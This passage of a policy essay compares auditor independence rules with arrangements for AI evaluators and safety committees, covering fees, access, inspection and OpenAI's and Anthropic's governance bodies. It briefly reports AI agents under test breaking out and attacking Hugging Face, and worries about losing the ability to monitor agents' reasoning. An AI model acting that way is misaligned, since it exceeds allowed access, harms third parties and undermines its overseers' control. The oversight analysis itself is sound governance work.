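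This suggests that a limit measured in years, borrowed from auditors who visit their clients, is too long for overseers who stay on site. It doesn't mean that an overseer should leave after 37 weeks. Partners at the largest clients work far longer hours than the median partner, and a quick conversation with a finance director may create more sympathy than a month alone at a computer.

It's hard to shorten an embedded evaluator's placement without losing its purpose. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that her team skipped a test to meet a deadline. A visiting evaluator would probably never hear this. The embedded evaluator hears it because the engineer has come to like and trust her, but that same relationship may make the evaluator hesitate to report something that could get the engineer into trouble. Avoiding such conversations would help the evaluator stay detached but make her much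 less useful.

A better arrangement would have the embedded evaluator gather evidence and record what she saw, while a colleague based outside the developer interpreted it and wrote the conclusions. Audits already have a mild version of this. The median reviewing partner spent only 51 hours a year on a client, enough to question the lead partner's judgments without getting to know everyone involved. The outside colleague would need more time than that and direct access to the raw evidence, because an embedded evaluator who had grown fond of the developer's staff could leave important evidence out of a summary.

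The embedded person should still rotate, perhaps after 12 to 18 months, with a month or two of overlap so that her successor can learn the systems. No handover can transfer the engineer's trust, so some information won't reach her successor at first.

A developer might also use rotation to get rid of an evaluator. In the 2017 draft, partners who left early for no apparent reason tended to have audits with more restatements and inspection problems, which suggests that audit firms were quietly replacing weak partners. An embedded evaluator who leaves early may have done poor work, or may have been too rigorous for the developer, as Carl Bass was for Enron. Her own organisation should therefore decide whether she leaves and record the reason, and the developer should have to accept a replacement with the same access.

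## Who chooses, pays and inspects the overseer

Even an audit firm that obeys every rule on shares, jobs, services and rotation depends on its client for next year's fee. American law limits the effects of this dependence in several ways, and the PCAOB inspects the firm's audits. AI evaluators face the same conflict of interest. They also need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, a problem that auditors mostly don't have.

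### Limits on the client's power

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act moved the choice of auditor from the managers whose figures the auditor checks to the audit committee, which also sets the fee. The company has to supply the money. A finance chief therefore can't punish a stubborn auditor by cutting her pay, but he can still complain about her to the committee, which may listen. The PCAOB interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025, and Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports that informal talks with management still play a meaningful part in how the chairs judge an auditor's quality and independence.

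Paragraph (c)(5) of Rule 2-01 bans contingent fees, which are fees that an auditor receives only for reaching a specified result or whose size depends on the result. The ban covers everything the firm sells to the client, including the audit. It stops explicit bargains but can't do much about implicit ones, such as an unwritten understanding that the auditor will lose the client after an adverse opinion.

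PCAOB Rule 3526 requires an audit firm to tell the audit committee in writing about ties that might affect the firm's independence. The firm must do this before taking on a client and at least once a year afterwards, discuss the possible effects with the committee, and confirm each year that it is independent. The committee can then object to a business deal or family connection, but it already knows about the audit fee, and investors don't see the written disclosure.

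Another rule makes it riskier to dismiss an auditor for disagreeing with management. A public company that changes auditors must announce within four business days whether the old one resigned or was dismissed, and must describe any significant disagreements over the accounts in roughly the last two years. The former auditor then writes a public letter saying whether it agrees with the company's version. Auditors may be reluctant to contradict a former client in front of their other clients, but the company can't count on their silence. AI developers appear to have no comparable duty when they stop inviting an evaluator.

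Nearly every public company pays its own auditor, which makes it hard to tell how much client payment reduces the accuracy of financial audits. The best comparison comes from pollution audits in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

The state of Gujarat required certain polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They left about half of 473 factories under the old system and made four changes for the rest:

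- The researchers assigned the auditors at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, fixed in advance.
- Independent technicians returned to some factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the technicians.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust). Back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful in the new one, so the problem was mostly their incentives rather than their skill or character.

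The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the normal variation between factories. The dirtiest factories made the biggest cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

Because the researchers assigned factories to the two systems at random, the evidence that the new system worked is much stronger than anything in the research on audit fees. But they introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. If back-checks produced most of the improvement, AI developers could perhaps go on paying their evaluators as long as someone inspected the evaluators. An inspectorate alone wouldn't be enough if most of the improvement came from random assignment and central payment.

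AI companies often choose their own evaluators, as the companies in Gujarat chose their auditors, and outsiders can't easily check either group's measurements. But there is no evidence that AI evaluators falsify results on a similar scale, and several of the best known take no fees from developers, so changing who pays might improve their work less than it improved the auditors'.

Back-checking would also be harder for AI models than for chimneys. A chimney's emissions have a legal limit, and a second technician can measure them again. A model's score on a test of hacking ability depends partly on how hard the tester tries to elicit that ability, so two honest evaluators could get different scores from the same model. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, specialists say that results often reveal little about how a model will behave outside the test. A back-checker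 could repeat the test and catch invented scores, but would find it harder to show that the evaluator had drawn too reassuring a conclusion from real scores.

Gujarat also had a regulator that could close a factory. Honest reports about AI models would improve safety in the same way only if someone acted on them.

### The rating agencies before 2008

Bond-rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade the risk that a borrower won't repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid the agencies to grade them. Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* explains that if one agency was reluctant to award the top grade, AAA, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, reported in 2011 that Moody's later downgraded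 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

The agencies had government recognition and valuable reputations. Scholl argues that neither helped because the penalties for a bad rating were years away and too small to threaten an agency, while a strict agency would lose business at once.

The agencies' models badly underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, which may have been an honest mistake. But shopping for ratings can do harm even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies make sincere estimates of a risk and one is too optimistic. If the bank can see the estimates before it chooses, it will hire that agency, and investors will see only the optimistic estimate. A developer that could choose among honest evaluators with different methods could do the same.

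Companies had also paid for ratings of their ordinary bonds since the 1970s, without a failure on this scale. One likely reason is that thousands of companies issue bonds, so an agency could offend one of them without losing much business. The mortgage business was far more concentrated. SEC examiners found in 2008 that 12 firms had arranged about 80% of the subprime mortgage deals in their sample. The products were also new, so the agencies had little experience to use in correcting their models. Frontier AI evaluators have even fewer customers, and the products they evaluate change faster.

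In 2010, Congress ordered the SEC to study whether an outside body should assign agencies to these deals. The SEC completed the study but never adopted the idea, and issuers still generally choose and pay the agencies. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, warns that AI audits could repeat the mistake, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

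### How many clients an evaluator would need

An auditor can more easily withstand losing a client if rules cap the share of its income that any one client can provide. Rule 2-01 has no such cap. In the European Union, an auditor that earns more than 15% of its fees from one listed company for three years running must discuss the risk to its independence with that company's audit committee. British rules generally stop a firm from auditing a listed company that will regularly provide more than 10% of the firm's income.

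An evaluator needs at least seven clients to keep each client's share of its revenue within a 15% cap, and at least ten for a 10% cap. Six clients paying equally would each supply 16.7% of revenue, while seven would each supply 14.3%. If clients pay unequally, the evaluator may need more of them, because some will supply more than the average share.

There are few frontier developers. Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, and one of them, Nvidia, is mainly a chip maker. An evaluator that earned all its income in equal shares from the other five would get 20% from each. To meet a 15% cap, it would have to earn at least a quarter of its income elsewhere. Under a 10% cap, it would have to earn at least half elsewhere.

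Whether an AI evaluator could meet a fee cap would therefore depend mostly on how much income it had from other sources. METR would meet it easily, because it relies on donations and refuses them even from frontier developers' employees. CNBC (2026) reported that METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. A small commercial evaluator would find the cap much harder to meet. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, worry that such organisations can become too reliant on regular contracts with one developer.

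A large consultancy would also pass, although it may have more to lose from offending a developer. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would embed evaluators from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and pay for them directly. NPR found that Accenture already had a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, and that the companies didn't address the possible conflict in their press releases. Rule 2-01 bars an auditor from direct business relationships with a client, except as an ordinary customer. Promoting the client's products would very probably breach the rule, and using staff from Faculty wouldn't avoid the breach, because the rule treats a firm and its divisions as one.

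Anthropic acknowledged the problem of payment. It said it was funding the work directly because the work was urgent and there was no settled way to pay independent evaluators. In the long run, it wants the money to come from pooled or government sources, according to CNBC.

### Dependence on access

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's auditor registry law, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She wondered what they were leaving out of their reports as a result. Her account is second-hand and she named nobody, but evaluators have an obvious reason to be careful, since one that loses access to the best models can no longer study them and may lose its donors too.

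Rule 2-01 doesn't list an auditor's dependence on the company for access among its forbidden ties, and there is little need for it to. If a company hides its records, the auditor can refuse to give an opinion, and the SEC won't normally accept accounts without one. The company therefore depends on the auditor too. An AI evaluator has no such leverage over a developer that is free to release its model without an evaluation.

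Developers often decide how much an evaluator can do. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, disclosed that it had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model and got four. AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its work to fit the time it had. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting non-profit, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

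OpenAI describes the relationship differently. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company sets up independent work as open-ended testing in which outside teams use their own methods. Both accounts could be accurate, because an evaluator can have complete freedom over its methods and still have only four days to use them.

METR's review for OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows how dependence on access works when no fee is involved. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

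- METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models.
- OpenAI defined the period and the questions that the review covered.
- The reviewers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The plan was for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice to answer questions and to give them more complete data.
- METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.
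- METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to its conclusions without an acceptable explanation. It reported no such redaction.

These are fairly good terms for a voluntary review, and OpenAI was more open than it had to be. But METR wrote in a footnote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it knew a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. These considerations affected its judgment when it drafted and edited the report and agreed redactions, though it stood by its substantive conclusions.

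An accountant who made this admission about an audit would be in serious trouble. But METR's admission doesn't prove that it was biased, since an evaluator that kept quiet would face the same pressure. Part of the motive was also public-spirited. Even a selfless evaluator might soften a report if it believed that a harsh one would make every developer more secretive. Independence rules can't fix this, because the evaluator has no conflicting interest to sell or give up. The pressure would go away only if developers had to let investigators in.

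### The OpenAI dismissals

An evaluator also needs people inside the developer who are willing to talk to it. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR review. He said OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he wrote in a post quoted in the Indian Express article *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking.

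Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said that OpenAI had fired her over access to an executive's email. She wrote that she had once needed the access for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports all three accounts. In a joint letter, the researchers warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly.

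OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what was in their letter, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It told NPR that each had broken the policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator. The company also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was completing contracts with outside assessors. It declined to discuss details because it generally keeps employment matters private. METR declined to comment.

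thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the first report in the *Wall Street Journal*, which cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the three researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. If they did, OpenAI had a legitimate complaint, since developers can't give evaluators deep access unless they can trust everyone involved to respect the limits on that access. Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence which side is right.

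The dismissals may make OpenAI's staff more cautious with evaluators either way, because employees who don't know the limits have good reason to say little. A contract for an evaluation should therefore state which employees may speak to the evaluator and what they may share, and should protect anyone who keeps to those terms. If the developer removes the evaluator's main contact during the work or soon afterwards, it should have to tell the evaluator why, as far as privacy allows. Federal law already gives auditors some protection of this kind by forbidding a company's officers and directors to mislead or coerce them.

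### Ways to make evaluators less dependent

| Remedy | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Effect on dependence on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Usually still the developer | All contributors | None by itself |
| Assignment by government | A public agency | The developer or a fund, at a fixed rate | Large, if the developer must accept the choice |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | Large, if the developer can't easily change insurer |
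| Guaranteed access | Depends on the law | Unchanged | Removes most of it |
| Publication rights | Unchanged | Unchanged | Small, since the developer can refuse the next visit |

Siegel-Singh favours a pooled fund paid for by companies and governments. If contributions are voluntary, the largest contributor can threaten to leave, so a compulsory levy would be safer. If five developers had to raise $71 million a year, the amount of METR's recent commitments, equal shares would be $14.2 million each. That is almost 3% of revenue for a developer at Illinois's $500 million threshold but a trivial sum for the largest, so a levy in proportion to revenue would be fairer.

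Of the remedies, assignment by government is closest to the Gujarat system and protects best against shopping. Scholl objects that random assignment removes the incentive for evaluators to compete by improving their methods. That is a real drawback, though an agency could reduce it by giving more work to evaluators whose results stood up to back-checks, much as Gujarat paid more for accuracy. The shortage of evaluators is a bigger obstacle. The field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed private verifiers. A random draw might send a biology specialist to test a model's hacking ability, so the agency would have to draw from a separate list for each risk, and some lists might have only two or three names.

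AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance. Under most current plans for licensed verifiers, including the FRONTIER Act in Congress, developers would typically select and pay the organisation that certifies them. An insurer, by contrast, would have its own capital at stake, so it should want an accurate assessment. The idea has a precedent in Germany, where, according to Koivula and Tlaie, entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after a brewery explosion in 1865. The association grew into the TÜV system of safety inspection.

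However, boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which ones were dangerous, and no single explosion could bankrupt the whole industry. Insurers have little experience of large AI accidents, and a disaster could cost more than all their capital. They have no financial reason to care about losses beyond that point. They may also not want to cover AI risks. Insurers have asked to exclude these risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle those requests. Insurance looks more useful for common, moderate harms than for catastrophes.

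Guaranteed access would help the unpaid evaluators most, since they depend on developers more for access than for money. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says investigators of an incident should be able to run the models involved, read complete records of what the models did, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A letter signed by more than 200 researchers and evaluators also asks developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff.

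A legal right of entry might make the developer's staff less helpful. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment is only a legal requirement. OpenAI's second and third invitations to METR came from goodwill, which no statute can create. But an evaluator that can return without an invitation needs less goodwill.

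Publication rights need a similar balance, because some findings would help criminals or expose trade secrets. The developer should give a reason from a fixed list for each redaction, and someone other than the developer should settle disputes. That would be stronger than METR's arrangement, in which OpenAI made the final decisions about the text and METR could only report that it disagreed.

For commercial evaluators, the most helpful change would be to assign them to developers and pay them from a levy. For non-profits that already refuse developers' money, guaranteed access matters more. Neither measure would stop an evaluator from doing careless work, which is why evaluators should also be inspected.

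### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

Any firm that audits an American public company must register with the PCAOB. The board inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 such companies, and at least every three years otherwise. The inspectors themselves choose which audits to review, some because they look risky and some at random. They then read the working papers and question the audit team, mainly to check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

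The board publishes a report on each firm that describes the audits with serious problems but doesn't name the clients. Criticisms of the firm's internal quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. For more serious misconduct, the board can fine the firm, ban individuals from the profession or revoke the firm's registration, which stops it from auditing public companies. The SEC oversees the board and can review its penalties.

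The PCAOB, which inspects auditors, gets $306 million of its $362.1 million budget for 2026 from a levy on public companies and brokers, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). Auditors don't pay for their inspections through a contract that they could cancel. Duflo and colleagues tested the same separation of payment from choice for auditors, and here it applies to the auditors' inspector.

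Some countries refused to let the board inspect their audit firms. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) uses this difference to compare foreign companies listed in the United States. Those whose auditors were open to inspection received more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in their financial controls. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with the Gujarat back-checks.

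Inspection also depends on surprise. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and used confidential information from them and from a contact still at the board to learn which of its audits the inspectors would examine. Staff then reworked some of the files. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's case, which also covered cheating on internal exams. The failure involved people moving from the inspector to the firm it inspected, so a one-year wait before auditors take finance jobs at a client would not have prevented it.

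Inspectors still find breaches of the independence rules more than twenty years after the board began. Inspection evidently hasn't ended these breaches, but without it few outsiders would know about them.

### The board in 2025 and 2026

The PCAOB has recently been politically weak. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and given its duties to the SEC, but the Senate removed the provision. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left that July at the SEC's request. The board's enforcement actions fell in 2025.

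In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and three new members to the PCAOB (Newsfile, *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB*, 2026). Logothetis had retired in 2019 after forty years at Ernst & Young. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires an accountant who chairs the board to have been out of practice for at least five years. The SEC also cut the board's budget by 9.4%.

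Before the new members arrived, the PCAOB had postponed a standard on how audit firms control the quality of their work. The new board has asked for views on changing its inspections, and Logothetis told staff to seek further comment on the standard, including on which requirements may be unnecessary (Mondaq, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*, 2026). In June, Logothetis outlined an overhaul of the inspection programme (Cohn, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, 2026). By August, the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

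The SEC may also take over more of the disciplining of auditors. In March it began hiring for a group to pursue auditors' misconduct, and National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) interprets this as a possible sign that the PCAOB will lose its leading role. A reasonable argument for the change is that the law makes the PCAOB keep its cases confidential until they end, and SEC Chief Accountant Hohl said that firms "slow roll" them to postpone the bad publicity. But the PCAOB doesn't seem to be giving up enforcement. In November it created five specialist units to investigate misconduct (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*).

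The same political appointees can change the leaders, budget and priorities of even a levy-funded inspectorate within about a year. These changes don't prove that inspections have become worse. A cheaper board might do the job well, and critics of the old one thought it was too burdensome.

### A PCAOB for AI evaluators

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would have final approval of its standards, and the non-profit could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation or punish bad work in other ways. They favour a private body because they hope it can keep up with the industry. They also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund published assessments of audit quality, which could start before any law passes.

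Such a body could be most useful early on by back-checking evaluators' work. It could pick a few evaluations each year without warning, rerun some of the tests on the same version of the model and compare the results. It could also read the evaluator's drafts to see whether a finding became milder after the developer commented on it. A second evaluator working in parallel would give a fresh opinion of the model, but wouldn't necessarily show how the first had reached its own.

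An inspector would struggle to discipline evaluators at first, because they have no equivalent of accepted auditing standards. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that even transparency was "quite poor overall". An inspector can punish an evaluator for inventing a test result or hiding a shareholding under almost any rules, but can hardly punish one for insufficient testing before anyone has agreed what counts as sufficient. Early inspections should probably concentrate on honesty, conflicts of interest and whether reports match the evidence.

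The threat to withdraw accreditation may also not be credible. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. If only two organisations can test for a particular biological risk, closing one might do more harm than its mistakes did. Smaller penalties, such as publishing the inspection report or barring an individual from leading evaluations, would be easier to use. The body would also have to recruit inspectors from the same small group of experts as evaluators and developers. As the KPMG case shows, it would therefore need its own rules on shareholdings and job moves.

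The proposal's biggest gap is that the inspectorate would have authority over evaluators but not developers. The PCAOB can rely on auditors having seen the client's records, because the client needs their opinion. An AI inspectorate could discover that SecureBio had four days to test a model but couldn't order OpenAI to give it twenty. Evaluators might then have to satisfy an inspector while still depending on the developer for permission to work. The inspectorate would need the power to obtain developers' records, hear evaluators' complaints about access and publicly name developers that refused. With those powers, even a small inspectorate could reduce the fear of exclusion that Bauer-Kahan described.

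## Members of AI safety committees

An outside evaluator can report that a model is dangerous, but someone else decides whether to release it. A safety committee with power over releases takes part in that decision, so its members have more in common with the directors on an audit committee than with an audit firm. American law has a separate independence test for those directors, which lets them own shares and sets no cooling-off period or term limit. A developer could therefore copy that test without holding its safety committee to most of the limits that auditors face.

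### The test for audit committee members

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act told the SEC to stop stock exchanges from listing any company whose audit committee fails certain standards. The SEC did this in Rule 10A-3, whose current text is in eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*. Every member must be a director of the company and must meet two conditions:

- The member may not accept any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company or its subsidiaries, apart from pay for serving on the board and its committees.
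- The member may not be an "affiliated person", which means someone who controls the company, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it.

The fee ban has no minimum. Companies asked for one, but in *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003) the SEC refused because Congress had banned "any" such fee. It added that if a fee was trivial, the company could easily find another supplier. The ban also covers payments to the member's spouse, minor children and any child who shares the member's home. If the member is a partner or executive at a law firm, consultancy or investment bank, that firm may not advise the company. A member who used to work for the company can keep drawing a fixed pension as long as it doesn't depend on further service.

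The affiliation test is much easier to pass. A director who is not an executive officer and owns no more than 10% of any class of voting shares passes. One who owns more may still pass if the facts show that he or she doesn't control the company. At a company worth $100 billion with a single class of shares, a member who is not an executive officer could own $10 billion in shares and still pass.

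The SEC's reason for wanting independent committees helps explain this tolerance. Managers face pressure to meet the market's short-term expectations, and pay linked to the share price can add to it. The SEC expected an independent committee to bring the company's interests back into line with those of its shareholders. A director who has held shares for years already has roughly the interest the SEC wanted. The New York Stock Exchange, which adds its own independence tests, also does not disqualify a director for a significant shareholding alone, according to FindLaw's *SEC Expected to Approve Final NYSE Corporate Governance Listing Standards*.

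The table compares the two tests. For the auditor, it assumes a partner who works on the audit.

| Tie to the company | Auditor under Rule 2-01 | Audit committee member under Rule 10A-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Owns 100 shares | Fails | Passes |
| Spouse has a junior sales job there | Passes | Fails |
| Earns $1,000 by giving business advice | Depends on the service | Fails |
| Left a job there last month | Must stay off audits of the period worked | Passes, unless the exchange's own rules forbid it |
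| Has served for 15 years | Fails, if leading the audit | Passes |

The directors' test is therefore lighter overall but stricter about side payments. An audit firm may sell its client tax advice if the audit committee approves, but a member of that committee may not be paid anything for the same advice. This makes sense because the committee is supposed to police the auditor's other work, which it could hardly do if its own members were selling services too.

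The penalties also differ. Rule 10A-2, reproduced in Deloitte's *Reports Under Section 10A*, makes it unlawful for an auditor to breach several independence rules, including those on banned services and partner rotation. Under Rule 10A-3, the exchange acts against the company, which can lose its listing but first gets a chance to fix the problem.

The SEC's reason for letting audit committee members own company shares doesn't apply to a safety committee. A safety committee is there mainly to protect people who don't own shares, and it may have to make decisions that shareholders dislike.

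### How OpenAI's committee began

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the best documented of these bodies. It was hardly independent at first. OpenAI (2024) announced in May that four directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, would lead the committee, which would make recommendations to the full board. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board and the committee later that summer.

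That September, OpenAI turned it into an oversight committee without Altman. Kolter became chair, and The Decoder listed the other members as Nakasone, Adam D'Angelo (chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora) and Nicole Seligman (a former general counsel of Sony).

### What the attorneys general required

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected, because they supervise charities, and each obtained promises in return for not doing so. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these terms on the committee:

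- It belongs to the Foundation's board, and a contract must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors get.
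- On safety and security, its members and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most work, benefits all of humanity. The mission-only term departs sharply from ordinary company law because it requires directors to ignore the investors who financed the company. It also replaces the SEC's "reasonable investor" standard with one closer to a reasonable member of the public.

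But the term governs only what members may consider and doesn't restrict what they own. The SEC also requires auditors to be impartial, yet it still bans them from holding a client's shares because nobody can observe what an auditor is actually considering. The memorandum contains no share ban, cooling-off period or term limit for committee members. It does require most of the company's directors to have no tie that could compromise their judgment, but the company's board decides who meets that standard. OpenAI must also have a conflict of interest policy, which may impose further restrictions.

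The memorandum also puts few limits on members serving on both boards. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must be off the company's board. The rest may serve on both. Rule 10A-3 has a similar exemption for directors who serve on the boards of a company and its affiliate. The SEC thought that a seat on a controlled subsidiary's board should not harm a director's independence, which is reasonable when the two companies have the same interests. But the Foundation is supposed to restrain the company, so a committee member's duties to the two could conflict.

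### What changed in 2026

*Not For Private Gain*, a campaign by two advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring, reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026. The campaign's most useful evidence on the committee is Kolter's testimony that May in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and had met no resistance. The committee has evidently used its power, though the public doesn't know which models he meant.

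Not For Private Gain (2026) also found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help the committee, whose members work part time. Audit committees have stronger formal powers, because Rule 10A-3 lets them hire their own lawyers and advisers and requires the company to pay whatever they decide is appropriate. The memorandum obliges OpenAI to give the Foundation staff and resources free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This right is weaker than it appears because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

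Rule 10A-3 also requires an audit committee to have a confidential, anonymous way for employees to raise concerns about the accounts. The memorandum has no equivalent protection. A similar channel to the safety committee might have helped the researchers OpenAI dismissed around the start of October, and colleagues who now fear speaking to outsiders. It would also give part-time members information that managers hadn't selected.

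The attack on Hugging Face in July raised doubts about how far the committee's oversight reaches. OpenAI's agents broke out during an internal evaluation, so the power to halt releases would not have stopped them. The committee's written remit covers "model development and deployment", which should include testing, but OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security". It is also unclear whether managers told the committee about earlier warning signs. On June 27, staff connected suspicious activity with the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it.

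On November 16, California sued the Foundation and the company. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight". OpenAI had already called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The allegations are unproven and don't establish that the committee did anything wrong. The case might reveal what the committee's members knew.

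Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the committee in September. He also joined the Foundation's board but is only a non-voting observer on the company's, so he and Kolter seem to satisfy Delaware's requirement for two separate directors. California calls for a "current" Foundation director other than the chair to leave or stay off the company's board, which could be read to mean someone already serving in 2025. That distinction seems technical, since a new director with no seat on the company's board serves the same purpose.

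OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. If it does, Rule 10A-3 would bar directors on the company's audit committee from accepting even a small consulting fee from the company. Federal law would have no equivalent rule for directors on the Foundation's safety committee, which can hold back a dangerous model.

### Anthropic's trust

Six companies have promised in the White House accord to have an independent board committee review their safety audits, but as National Law Review points out, the accord doesn't prescribe how the committee should operate. Anthropic already had a different kind of body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When Anthropic announced it in 2023, the trustees had the power to choose some of the company's directors and, over time, a majority. They had to be "financially disinterested", which rules out owning Anthropic's shares. They serve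 one-year terms and elect their own successors.

Anthropic's trustees were meant to influence releases only indirectly, by choosing directors. OpenAI's committee can stop a release itself, but the memorandum doesn't restrict its members' shareholdings. Applying the stricter financial rule to the people with more direct power would make more sense.

The trust's one-year terms are less attractive. A trustee who needs a new term every year has a reason to please whoever grants it. At Anthropic the other trustees grant it, which is much better than leaving it to the chief executive, but members of a small group that renews itself can also become reluctant to disagree.

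### Deciding and attesting

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model's safeguards block 97% of attempts to get help with a weapon. The evaluator attests to that figure, which means vouching for it to people who can't check it. The safety committee must then decide whether 97% is good enough, which depends on how bad the remaining 3% could be, what the model is useful for, and whether a month's delay would improve the safeguards. Two people who fully trust the evaluator might still decide differently.

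Under auditor independence rules, that decision is a management function, so applying those rules in full to a safety committee would disqualify every member for doing the committee's work.

The ban on self-review doesn't work for the committee for a similar reason. If the committee approves a safeguard in March and the safeguard fails in June, its members must reconsider their own decision. An auditor could withdraw and let another firm look at the matter, but the committee can't, because responding to the consequences of its decisions is part of its job. Its members may be slow to admit a mistake, so someone else should report to them on how the safeguard performed.

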